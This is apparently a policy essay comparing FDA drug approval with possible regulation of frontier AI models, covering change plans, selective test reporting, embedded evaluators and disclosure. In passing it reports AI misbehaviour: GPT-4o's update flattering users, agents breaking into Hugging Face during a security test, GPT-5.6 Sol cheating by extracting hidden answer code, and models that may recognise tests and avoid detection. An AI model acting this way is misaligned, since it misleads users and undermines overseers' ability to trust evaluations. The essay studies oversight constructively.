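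The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of the weights in a small open model from the Qwen series. With long reasoning mode on, the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly because it no longer got stuck repeating itself until it ran out of space. But the unedited model already scored between 44% and 52% with that mode off, which is the default, so the edit gained little over leaving it off.

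### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year without changing its name. On April 24, 2025, the company began rolling out an update that made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

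*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, is an unusually frank account of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of the model's ability and behavior generally looked good, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch concentrated on direct harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

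None of the launch tests tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behavior discourage it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the favorable numbers over their impressions. The A/B test was especially misleading because many people enjoy flattery, so flattering responses tend to score well in a test of what people like.

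The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal and changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early explanation was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It rewrote the system instructions that night, which removed much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. The full rollback took about a day.

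OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. Under a drug-style rule, it would probably have proposed one of the two lighter categories. The strictest category would not have solved the problem either. A regulator could have repeated every launch test and found the same good results, because the suite lacked the test that was needed.

Monitoring and a quick rollback worked much better. A rule for AI should copy the drug label's asymmetry and let a developer return to an approved version without asking permission. It should also allow emergency repairs like OpenAI's rewritten instructions, which a mandatory 30-day wait would have delayed while the model kept flattering users. The developer could file the test results afterward.

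### Use before release, and copies nobody can recall

A rule that applies at public release does not cover anything the developer does with the model before then. Drugs that never reach the market mostly sit on a shelf, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, and there is little risk that someone will seize them and use them for something else. But a developer can use an unreleased model as soon as training ends and give it access to the company's own code and computers. Thieves can also copy the model's weights before release.

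Developers do use models this way. Marcus was already arguing about GPT-6 Astra's significance in *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* while OpenAI was testing the model internally. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) shows that the GPT-6.2 system card has a section on internal deployment, but readers don't get that section until the model is released to the public.

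Even a safety test can cause damage outside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48% was partly a response to that incident. Requiring approval before sale would not have prevented the break-in, because it happened during the testing that the approval decision would rely on.

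Drug law addresses early exposure by requiring an IND before human trials. The equivalent point for a model might be when the developer first connects it to the internet or to important systems, including the developer's own. A notice at that point would describe what access the model has and how staff can shut it off. This notice would be narrower than Salvador's proposed gate before training, and easier to judge.

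Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, create the opposite problem. The drug rule requires the company that holds the approval to report changes. Once the weights are public, thousands of people can alter their copies, most of whom have no relationship with a regulator. Qwen's developer didn't have to approve the edit to its model's weights, or even know about it. One way a regulator can end up with incomplete information, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is to make a well-informed decision about the original model but never see the modified one.

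The developer of an open-weight model also cannot undo a release. It can take down its download page, but existing copies will keep working. OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o in a day because it ran the model on computers it controlled.

A review of an open-weight model therefore has to cover what other people could cheaply turn it into. Testers would need to train away its refusals, give it good agent software and then run the tests for dangerous abilities. They should give no credit for filters on the developer's servers, because a downloaded copy runs without them. Researchers are working on models that resist harmful modification, but Carpenter and Ezell consider it an open question how much such methods can help. If they don't help much, approval has to be stricter for an open-weight model than for the same model kept on a company's servers, because the developer can't recall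 weights that people have already downloaded.

### Approving changes in advance

FDA has a way to review products that are meant to keep changing. Since December 2022, federal law has let the agency authorize a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without filing a new application for each one. FDA has written guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

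A plan has three main parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second is a protocol for making and testing them, which specifies the data the manufacturer will use and the score a new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A manufacturer might plan to retrain a program that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans every year, using images from new brands of scanner. Under the plan, each new version has to find at least 92% of the strokes in a set of 3,000 scans not used in training, without raising more false alarms than the original. If the new version passes, the manufacturer releases it and documents the result; otherwise, the old version stays in use. A version that also looked for tumors would fall outside the plan and need a new application, because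 the device's intended use would have changed.

Drug law contains a smaller version of the same idea. Under 21 CFR 314.70, a sponsor can ask FDA to approve a protocol that sets the tests and passing results for a type of manufacturing change in advance. FDA may then let the sponsor report such a change under a less demanding reporting category.

Suppose a regulator has approved a frontier model called Heron. The file fixes its weights, system instructions, agent software, maximum computing time and safeguards, and it includes a change plan. Over the next few months, the developer makes three updates.

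| Update to Heron | Category | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| It moves the same weights to new servers | Note in the file | Show on 10,000 fixed prompts that both copies assign nearly the same probabilities to each next word |
| It loosens a filter that has been blocking harmless security questions | Partial retesting | Show that the filter still stops at least 98% of 2,000 known harmful requests, and give outside attackers 200 hours to get around it |
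| It trains the model further on user ratings and lets the agent software keep its reasoning between steps | Full retesting | Repeat every test on the new combination, then release it to a small group first |

Moving the model to new servers is like replacing a factory machine with one of the same design. It is also the only one of the three updates that the developer can test with something like a bioequivalence study, because the model's outputs should be almost the same.

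Loosening the filter changes what users can get out of Heron, so the developer has to repeat the tests that involve the filter. The old tests of what the model can do without its filter still apply, because the weights, tools and computing time are the same as before.

The last update combines one change that resembles OpenAI's April 2025 change with another that resembles the adapted ARC-AGI-3 setup. Testing them separately would miss any effects that appear only when they are combined. The small first release is meant to catch problems that the full set of tests can also miss, as happened with GPT-4o.

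The plan also has to say which version each update must be compared with. Suppose the filter stops 98% of harmful requests at approval, and the rule lets each update stop up to one percentage point less than the version before it. After ten updates that all passed, the filter could be stopping only 88%, and the share of harmful requests getting through would have risen sixfold, from 2% to 12%. The developer should have to compare each version with the one the regulator approved.

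### Whether anyone can sort the changes beforehand

Critics can reasonably object that this sorting requires knowing in advance which changes matter. The detailed categories in FDA's *Changes to an Approved NDA or ANDA*, which range from factory sites to labels, draw on long experience with how medicines go wrong. No one has comparable experience with frontier AI. OpenAI misjudged the GPT-4o update even though it knows its own models better than any regulator does.

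A partial answer is to make full retesting the default. The plan would list the few kinds of change that have been shown to need less testing, and every other change would get the full set of tests. The regulator would then only have to recognize some safe changes, such as Heron's move to new servers, rather than predict which changes are dangerous. If an update of a listed kind caused trouble, that kind of change would go back to full retesting. OpenAI has drawn a similar lesson from its own mistake and now says that no launch is "small".

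This answer would cause long delays, though, because most updates that customers care about involve new training or better agent software. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If each had needed a review as long as FDA's initial 180-day cycle, reviewing them one after another would have taken 900 days. A developer facing that delay would either save up its improvements for rare, large releases or lobby to add more kinds of change to the list. Rare releases would be easier to review, but they would delay fixes for safety problems that the developer had not classed as emergencies.

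While he was FDA commissioner, Robert Califf doubted that regulators could keep up even with medical AI. He and two colleagues warned in a 2024 *JAMA* paper that the effort needed to evaluate AI models repeatedly "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme." MedTech Dive reported that the FDA had by then authorized around 1,000 devices that use AI, but no large language model.

Califf's warning applies only partly to frontier models. A regulator would have far fewer than 1,000 of them to monitor, so it could spend much more on each. But a frontier model needs tests for hacking, biology, manipulation and whatever else people might use it for, whereas a stroke detector has one job, and a doctor can eventually find out whether the patient had a stroke. Automation makes some of these tests cheap to repeat, but 200 hours of skilled attackers' time costs about as much for the fifth update as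 for the first.

Califf and his colleagues wanted companies to do more of the assessment and thought that FDA might need new legal powers. They also found that neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped to keep checking AI where people use it. A frontier model's developer already has the computers, staff and earlier test results, so it will probably run most of the repeat tests whatever the law says. A regulator will have to decide which of those tests to run again itself.

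## Who runs the tests and what a reviewer can check

Drug companies test their own products, a practice that critics often object to in AI companies. The sponsor designs the trials, pays for them, recruits the hospitals and analyzes the results, and FDA rarely runs a trial of its own to check. The two industries differ in the rules around the tests. The drug industry's rules make it hard for a sponsor to run a weak trial unnoticed or to hide a bad result.

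### The rules around a drug trial

Before a sponsor sees any results, it has to file a protocol with FDA that names the main outcome, the number of patients and the planned analysis. If the main outcome for the heart failure pill is deaths after one year, the sponsor can't quietly switch to hospital visits after six months because those look better. It normally has to tell FDA before it changes a protocol midway.

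Much of this commitment is also public. Sponsors have to register most trials beyond phase I on ClinicalTrials.gov around the time the first patient joins. A researcher who finds a registered trial with no results at least knows that something is missing.

Inspectors can compare the sponsor's data with a hospital's charts, and FDA's statisticians can reanalyze the data on each patient. FDA can refuse an application that contains an untrue statement about anything important, and knowingly deceiving a federal agency is a crime. The trial registry's rules are enforced less consistently, but a sponsor that hides a trial from FDA risks the drug's approval.

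The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates most new medicines for the European Union, does much less recalculation. Companies usually send it summaries, or individual patients' data in PDF listings, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. A statistician has to turn such a listing back into a dataset before running an analysis that the company didn't choose. The agency's scientific committee can request data in a usable format but doesn't get it by default (Rueckbeil, 2024, *Clinical trials raw data pilot*).

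EMA has been testing whether it should get the data every time. Its pilot, described in EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, had included only five applications by the end of 2023, all from companies that volunteered. In a survey of participants, 83% saw some value in having the data from the start. Regulators could answer some of their own questions instead of sending them to the company, and the analysis helped most when a drug's benefits and risks were finely balanced. The pilot also revealed a shortage of statistical programmers. Under the HMA/EMA Network Data Steering Group's *NDSG workplan 2026-2028* (2026), routine submission will be phased in over those three years.

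European regulators have approved medicines for decades without routinely recomputing the results. A dossier system can apparently work without this if the regulator can demand the data when something looks wrong and can inspect the hospitals where the trials were run.

### The same list for a frontier model

Most of these checks have only a partial counterpart for frontier AI in the United States.

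| Check | Drugs | Frontier models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A plan before testing | The sponsor files each trial's protocol with FDA | The developer publishes a general safety framework, which it writes itself |
| Public registration | Most trials after phase I | No registry of evaluations |
| A duty to report every test | Yes, including abandoned trials | No; the developer summarizes its risk assessments |
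| On-site inspection | FDA inspectors with legal authority | Private evaluators at some developers, by agreement |
| Raw data | FDA receives data on each patient | Some evaluators see test transcripts and training records |
| Penalties | Refusal, withdrawal or prosecution | State fines, mostly for false statements or broken commitments |

The safety framework is a weak substitute for a protocol. The Illinois law requires a developer to review its framework every year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). But the developer can change its prompts, tools and scoring from one test to the next without changing the framework. The requirement for a statement on third-party evaluators is also easy to meet, because a developer that used none can report that.

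The developer usually chooses the tests, the elicitation effort, the pass mark and the results it reports. For example, OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra against its own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, which covers finding unknown security flaws and exploiting them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to the model's system card, OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, strengthened its protections and launched the model.

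OpenAI published that result even though it was unwelcome, so a developer's freedom to choose doesn't always lead to flattering reports. But OpenAI also wrote the threshold, judged the model against it and decided which protections were enough. For a drug, FDA would make the last two decisions.

### How choosing among tests changes the result

Suppose a model can break into well-protected networks, and its developer tests for this with five setups that differ in their prompts, tools and computing time. Each setup has a 0.3 probability of missing the ability, independently of the others. The probability that all five find it is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the probability that at least one misses it is about 0.83. If one does, a developer that is free to choose which result to report can report that one.

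Such a report can mislead a reader even if every number in it is accurate. Suppose she starts out believing that there is a 50% chance the model has the ability, and that no setup ever produces a false positive.

| What the developer does | Chance of a clean report if the model has the ability | Chance that the model has the ability, given a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Runs one setup, chosen in advance | 30% | 23% |
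| Runs five and reports the most reassuring | 83% | 45% |
| Runs five and reports all of them | 0.24% that all five are clean | 0.24% |

A reader who assumes that the developer ran only one test will think the risk has fallen to 23%. If the developer chose that result from five tests, the risk is still 45%, only slightly below her starting estimate. If all five tests had come back clean and the developer had reported them all, the results would have been very reassuring.

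An engineer may have an honest reason to throw out a test setup, such as a bug in one of its tools, but he will probably look harder for bugs when the result is inconvenient, even if he doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

This depends heavily on the assumption that the setups are independent, though. Real setups share the same model and often the same tasks, so they tend to miss the same things. If they always missed the same things, the developer would gain nothing by choosing among them, and a reader would learn no more from five clean results than from one.

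Scoring rules create the same freedom even with only one set of data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

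METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR published all three figures and considered none of them robust. A developer that wanted its model to look less capable could have quoted only the 11-hour figure and pointed out that it came from METR's usual method.

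OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports describe the test setup and the claim the test was meant to support. That helps, but if a developer tried five setups, even an excellent description of one leaves out the other four. Drug-style registration would address this more directly and with less work. The developer would file a dated list of its setups and scoring rules before testing, then report the result of each setup.

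A regulator would also need a rule for combining the results. In a test of dangerous ability, the highest score should normally count, because a model that breaks into a network under one setup in five can break into networks. FDA, by contrast, can reasonably weigh a good drug trial against a bad one. Counting the highest score produces more false alarms. If each of five setups independently has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 23%. Someone would therefore have to read the transcript of the successful attempt to check whether the model really did what the score implies.

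### What outside evaluators have seen

An outside evaluator can catch a favorable choice of test setup by trying others. That takes time with the model, and evaluators have often had little of it. One week before OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, METR got an earlier checkpoint (a version saved before the model was final), according to a METR note copied by Longterm Wiki. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR also had little time with OpenAI's o3 and expected that more work to draw out the model's abilities would have produced higher scores.

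Too little has been published to say how much time outside evaluators typically get before launch. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects the published access times and finds that many models had outside testing with no stated duration. Even a stated duration can mislead, because an evaluator who got access seven days before launch did not necessarily have seven days to test.

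Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements. *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's own account, says the British institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. It tested the safeguards on GPT-5 and OpenAI's Agent weekly, using tools that OpenAI doesn't give the public.

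In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates. It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant." OpenAI therefore decides which outside findings, including those from government, appear in its own document. FDA's reviewers publish their disagreements with a sponsor even if the sponsor considers them irrelevant.

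By June 2026, METR was getting more access. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its post. The informal understanding was that they would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions after their review. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

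The largest change came in the fall, when Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's first findings from this assessment show what a reviewer gains by seeing the private file. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better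 than "less than two."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a reader with only the public report could not have checked.

A reviewer still can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. METR was free to share its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is a real improvement on a right to block the whole post.

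OpenAI followed in November with agreements for four "embedded" assessors, who work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access differs a good deal:

- Apollo has six people there for four months. They are examining whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control, both in tests and in use inside the company.
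- METR is studying one large training run. It can choose what to look for within that run, using sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

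Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publicly explain how any redaction affects its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as an essential part of the arrangement.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program and the choice of assessors but found that the access fell well short of that promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. Many safety researchers made the same complaint about access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

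OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible when assessors find a way around a safeguard, since publishing it early would help attackers. It is harder to justify when they judge that a model is risky overall, because the company could release the model in the meantime.

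### The dismissals at OpenAI

These arrangements depend heavily on employees who are willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, covers both sides.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust, but gave no details of what they had done.

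Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to a letter from the three, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the three also warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

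Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more harshly against people it finds troublesome. Outsiders can't judge without knowing what the researchers shared.

Whatever the reason, OpenAI's remaining staff now have grounds to be more careful with evaluators. An FDA inspector relies less on what employees volunteer because she has legal authority to see trial records. Under the terms OpenAI and Apollo agreed five weeks later, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. These terms let OpenAI protect its secrets, but they also prevent Apollo from reporting a problem on an employee's word alone.

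### What an AI reviewer can do that FDA cannot

Tests of frontier models are much easier to repeat than drug trials. FDA's statisticians can reanalyze the heart failure trial, but they can't repeat it. That would take several years and thousands of new patients, half of whom would have to go without a promising treatment. A reviewer with the same model and test setup as the developer can rerun many evaluations in days and change any part of the setup that looks suspicious. For example, a reviewer who thinks the developer's limit of ten minutes per attempt was too short can raise it to ten hours.

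Repeating a test also makes rare behavior easier to detect. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one attempt out of 200, on average. A developer that makes 50 attempts has a 78% chance of never seeing it. A reviewer who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of missing it. To get a similar improvement in a drug trial, a sponsor would have to enroll 20 times as many patients.

Because of this advantage, the lack of rules for AI tests matters less than it would for drugs. A reviewer doesn't have to trust the developer's choice among five setups if she can run all five, plus a sixth of her own. But she needs the exact model, the agent software, enough computing power and, for tests of dangerous ability, a version without safeguards. Public customers can't count on getting any of these, so the advantage belongs almost entirely to evaluators the developer lets in.

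Some tests are also hard to repeat. An uplift study compares how well people do a dangerous task, or one similar to it, with and without a model. To rerun the study, a reviewer has to recruit new people, much as a drug company would for a trial.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. Running the test again won't help if the model recognizes it every time. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the evaluation environment. The model also cheated openly, which somewhat reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behavior too. If a later model misbehaved less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR doesn't think ordinary tests before release can settle whether it had, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

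Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders have often tested only the final version, shortly before release, when the developer may already have used the model internally for months. Many of the risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which rerunning tests can't measure. To assess these, a reviewer needs something closer to an FDA inspection.

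### Audits from 2028

Illinois will require a kind of inspection. Every year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance with the law's framework requirements, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies. MS Law Group says the auditor must assess whether the company follows its own framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. Carahsoft, a government technology vendor, says the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and the public gets a summary within 30 days. The maximum fines are the same as New York's.

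An audit like this could catch selective reporting without rerunning any tests. The auditor would compare the developer's internal log of test runs with the results in its published report. If the log listed five setups and the report described one, the auditor could ask why. This works only if the developer keeps a complete log and the auditor treats the four missing setups as a material gap. The law would be stronger if it explicitly required the log.

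The audit is a weaker check on the tests themselves. If a company follows a poor framework perfectly, the auditor may have little to report except the framework's gaps. A yearly audit would also often describe models that the company had already replaced. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 within about six months in 2026.

Another familiar problem is that the company hires its own auditor. A ban on financial interests stops the auditor from owning shares in the company, but the auditor still wants the contract again next year. Drug companies' fees also pay for much of FDA's review work, but a sponsor can't choose a more lenient reviewer. Illinois could reduce the problem by assigning auditors itself, though it would first need enough of them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year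 and a half to build the necessary expertise.

### Research centers as assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposes using assessors whom the developer doesn't pay. The paper starts from a weakness in Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency has a role in setting the classified standard for a "covered frontier model" and also makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. If the standard is poor or someone applies it wrongly, no outside expert is in a position to notice.

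The proposal would have the Defense Department bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. Its candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centers at MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the decisions after the centers did the assessments, much as the government now approves cloud computing services for its own use.

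This deals with the payment problem better than the Illinois audit does. It also puts a second group of experts between the developer and the official who decides, somewhat as FDA separates its reviewers from the director who signs. The federation accepts that another step adds time and expense but considers both manageable because the centers already hold government contracts.

These centers are independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department funds them and is also a potential customer for the models. After Anthropic's dispute with the administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons, a developer might reasonably doubt that a center would stay neutral if its sponsor wanted a particular answer. Publishing the centers' disagreements would help, but they couldn't explain many of their reasons because the benchmark is classified.

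The order's limits would also apply to the centers. The order covers cyber abilities, so the centers would not check tests for biological weapons or for a model that resists its developer's control. Because the framework is voluntary, a developer that disliked the centers' methods could decline to submit its model.

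## Who writes the public summary

After the FDA approves a drug, it publishes its staff's reviews, including the doubts they raised. The main public account of a frontier model's safety is the system card, which the developer's staff write. In both cases, the author summarizes a file that almost nobody else can read, so readers depend on the author's choice of what to leave out.

A developer can produce a misleading card without lying, by describing nine reassuring tests at length and leaving out a tenth that was worrying. FDA's reviewers have biases too, but unlike a developer, they don't lose sales when they report a bad result.

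This arrangement also hurts honest developers. A reader who can't see the file can't tell a complete card from an incomplete one, so she has to be skeptical of both. A developer that includes everything therefore earns little extra trust.

Outsiders can't measure how much system cards leave out because the developers' files are private. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where FDA researchers had access to both the agency's confidential reasons and the companies' public accounts of those reasons.

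### What drug companies said about their refusals

For a long time, FDA published its letter refusing a drug only if it later approved that drug. The company usually wrote the only public account of the refusal. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at FDA and later of Ulrich and Lurie, checked those accounts with five colleagues.

*Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie et al., 2015) covers all 61 applications for which FDA's drug center first issued a complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013. Lurie and colleagues looked for the company's press release about each one, divided the letters and press releases into separate statements, and sorted these into seven subject areas and 64 narrower ones. They then checked which of FDA's statements the company had also made, counting a match if the press release covered the same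 issue as the letter.

| In FDA's letters | Number | Covered in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for refusal | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Reasons concerning efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting higher death rates in treated patients | 7 | 1 |

The companies left out 594 of the 687 reasons, or about 86%. They issued no press release after 11 of the 61 letters, and after another 13 the press release matched nothing in the letter. In those 24 cases, a person relying on press releases would have learned none of FDA's reasons.

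The study measured what companies left out, and omissions are harder for readers to detect than false statements. Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) that publishing the letters would help counteract misconceptions about why the FDA refuses to approve drugs.

Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, objected to the study because nobody had checked how many of the omitted reasons were material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor. The letters gave an average of about 11 reasons each, and some were probably minor. Companies also disclosed information in securities filings. For 33 letters, the researchers found both a press release and a filing, and in seven of those cases the filing gave more information from the letter. Karst and Torrente also pointed out that FDA wanted to publish the letters and was therefore hardly a neutral judge.

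These objections weaken the 14% figure more than they do the last two rows of the table. A new trial can delay a drug for years, and most investors and patients would want to know that FDA had asked for one. A higher death rate can arise by chance, and seven letters is a small number, but it's hard to see why six companies would have thought it too minor to mention.

A reader could also learn little from a company's silence about new trials. FDA asked for a new trial in 32 of the 61 letters, or 52%, and in 13 of those cases the company didn't mention the request in a press release. FDA didn't ask for a trial in the other 29 cases, and we can assume that no company announced a trial that FDA hadn't requested. Companies were therefore silent in 42 cases, and in 13 of them, or 31%, FDA had asked for a new trial. If the agency had written the announcements and always included such requests, that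 share would have been zero.

Companies disclosed even less when FDA refused to review an application at all. FDA can do this if an application is too incomplete, and it tells the company in a refuse-to-file letter. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, found that companies disclosed only 16 of 103 such letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

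These percentages don't apply directly to frontier AI. A system card can run to hundreds of pages, so it has room for far more than a press release of a page or two. The drug companies were also explaining a failure, whereas a developer publishes a system card to accompany a launch. But the motive to omit information is similar, and there has been at least one mild case of omission. Anthropic said publicly that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, when its private estimate was just under a twofold speedup.

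### FDA starts publishing its letters

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed publishing refusal letters. Drug companies replied that the letters contained confidential information about unapproved drugs, so FDA could not legally release them without permission (Gaffney 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). The agency didn't act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, a later commissioner, also favored publication but gave up on it. He later said that redacting the letters would have required too many staff (Life Science Leader, *An Incomplete Response*).

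In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024. It cited the study by Lurie and colleagues and said sponsors "often misrepresent the rationale" behind its decisions.

 

FDA acknowledged that all the letters in that first batch concerned drugs it had since approved. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that the agency had already published most of them in the drugs' approval packages, so the main gain was that people could find them in one place.

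The second batch, released in September 2025, contained 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications. FDA also promised to release future letters promptly after sending them.

The agency kept this promise for about seven months. Dickos and Butler (2026) write in *CRL Release Update* that letters came out "at a steady clip" until April 2026. Then the law firm Covington & Burling filed a petition for an unnamed drug company, asking FDA to stop publishing the letters or at least to give companies notice and time to contest the redactions. FDA paused the releases in April but didn't confirm the pause until July, when Fierce Biotech asked about it.

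Days later, on July 10, FDA posted 14 more letters. Fierce Biotech reported that one company had announced FDA's refusal of its application that same day, but the oldest letter, dated April 23, was already 11 weeks old. FDA had redacted some of the letters so heavily that whole sections were unreadable, according to PharmaVoice. On October 2, an agency official restated the commitment to openness about refusals in FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). Six weeks later, Liu reported that the releases appeared to have stopped again.

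While FDA was publishing its refusal letters, investors could check companies' accounts against them. Corcept, which makes a drug for Cushing's syndrome, had given its own account of a refusal. FDA then published a letter in which it said it had warned the company several times, before the application, about the adequacy of its clinical program. Shareholders have since sued Corcept, alleging that it misrepresented the application, PharmaVoice reported. Disc Medicine published its refusal letter itself when it announced the refusal in February 2026.

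Analysts interviewed for BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* believe companies now disclose more about refusals. One of them, Ritu Baral of TD Cowen, said she had not yet seen a formal study of the effect. Repeating the 2015 comparison on letters from before and after September 2025 would be a good way to test it.

Critics disagree about how FDA should fix its program of publishing complete response letters. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued that publishing letters about unapproved drugs breaks the agency's own regulations, as Eglovitch reported in June 2026. Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her coauthors want FDA to keep publishing the letters, but with a deadline and written standards for redaction. Companies would justify each redaction by page and line, and FDA would make the final decision. According to Craven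 (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, FDA would publish a short neutral summary of its reasons if the redactions made a letter unreadable.

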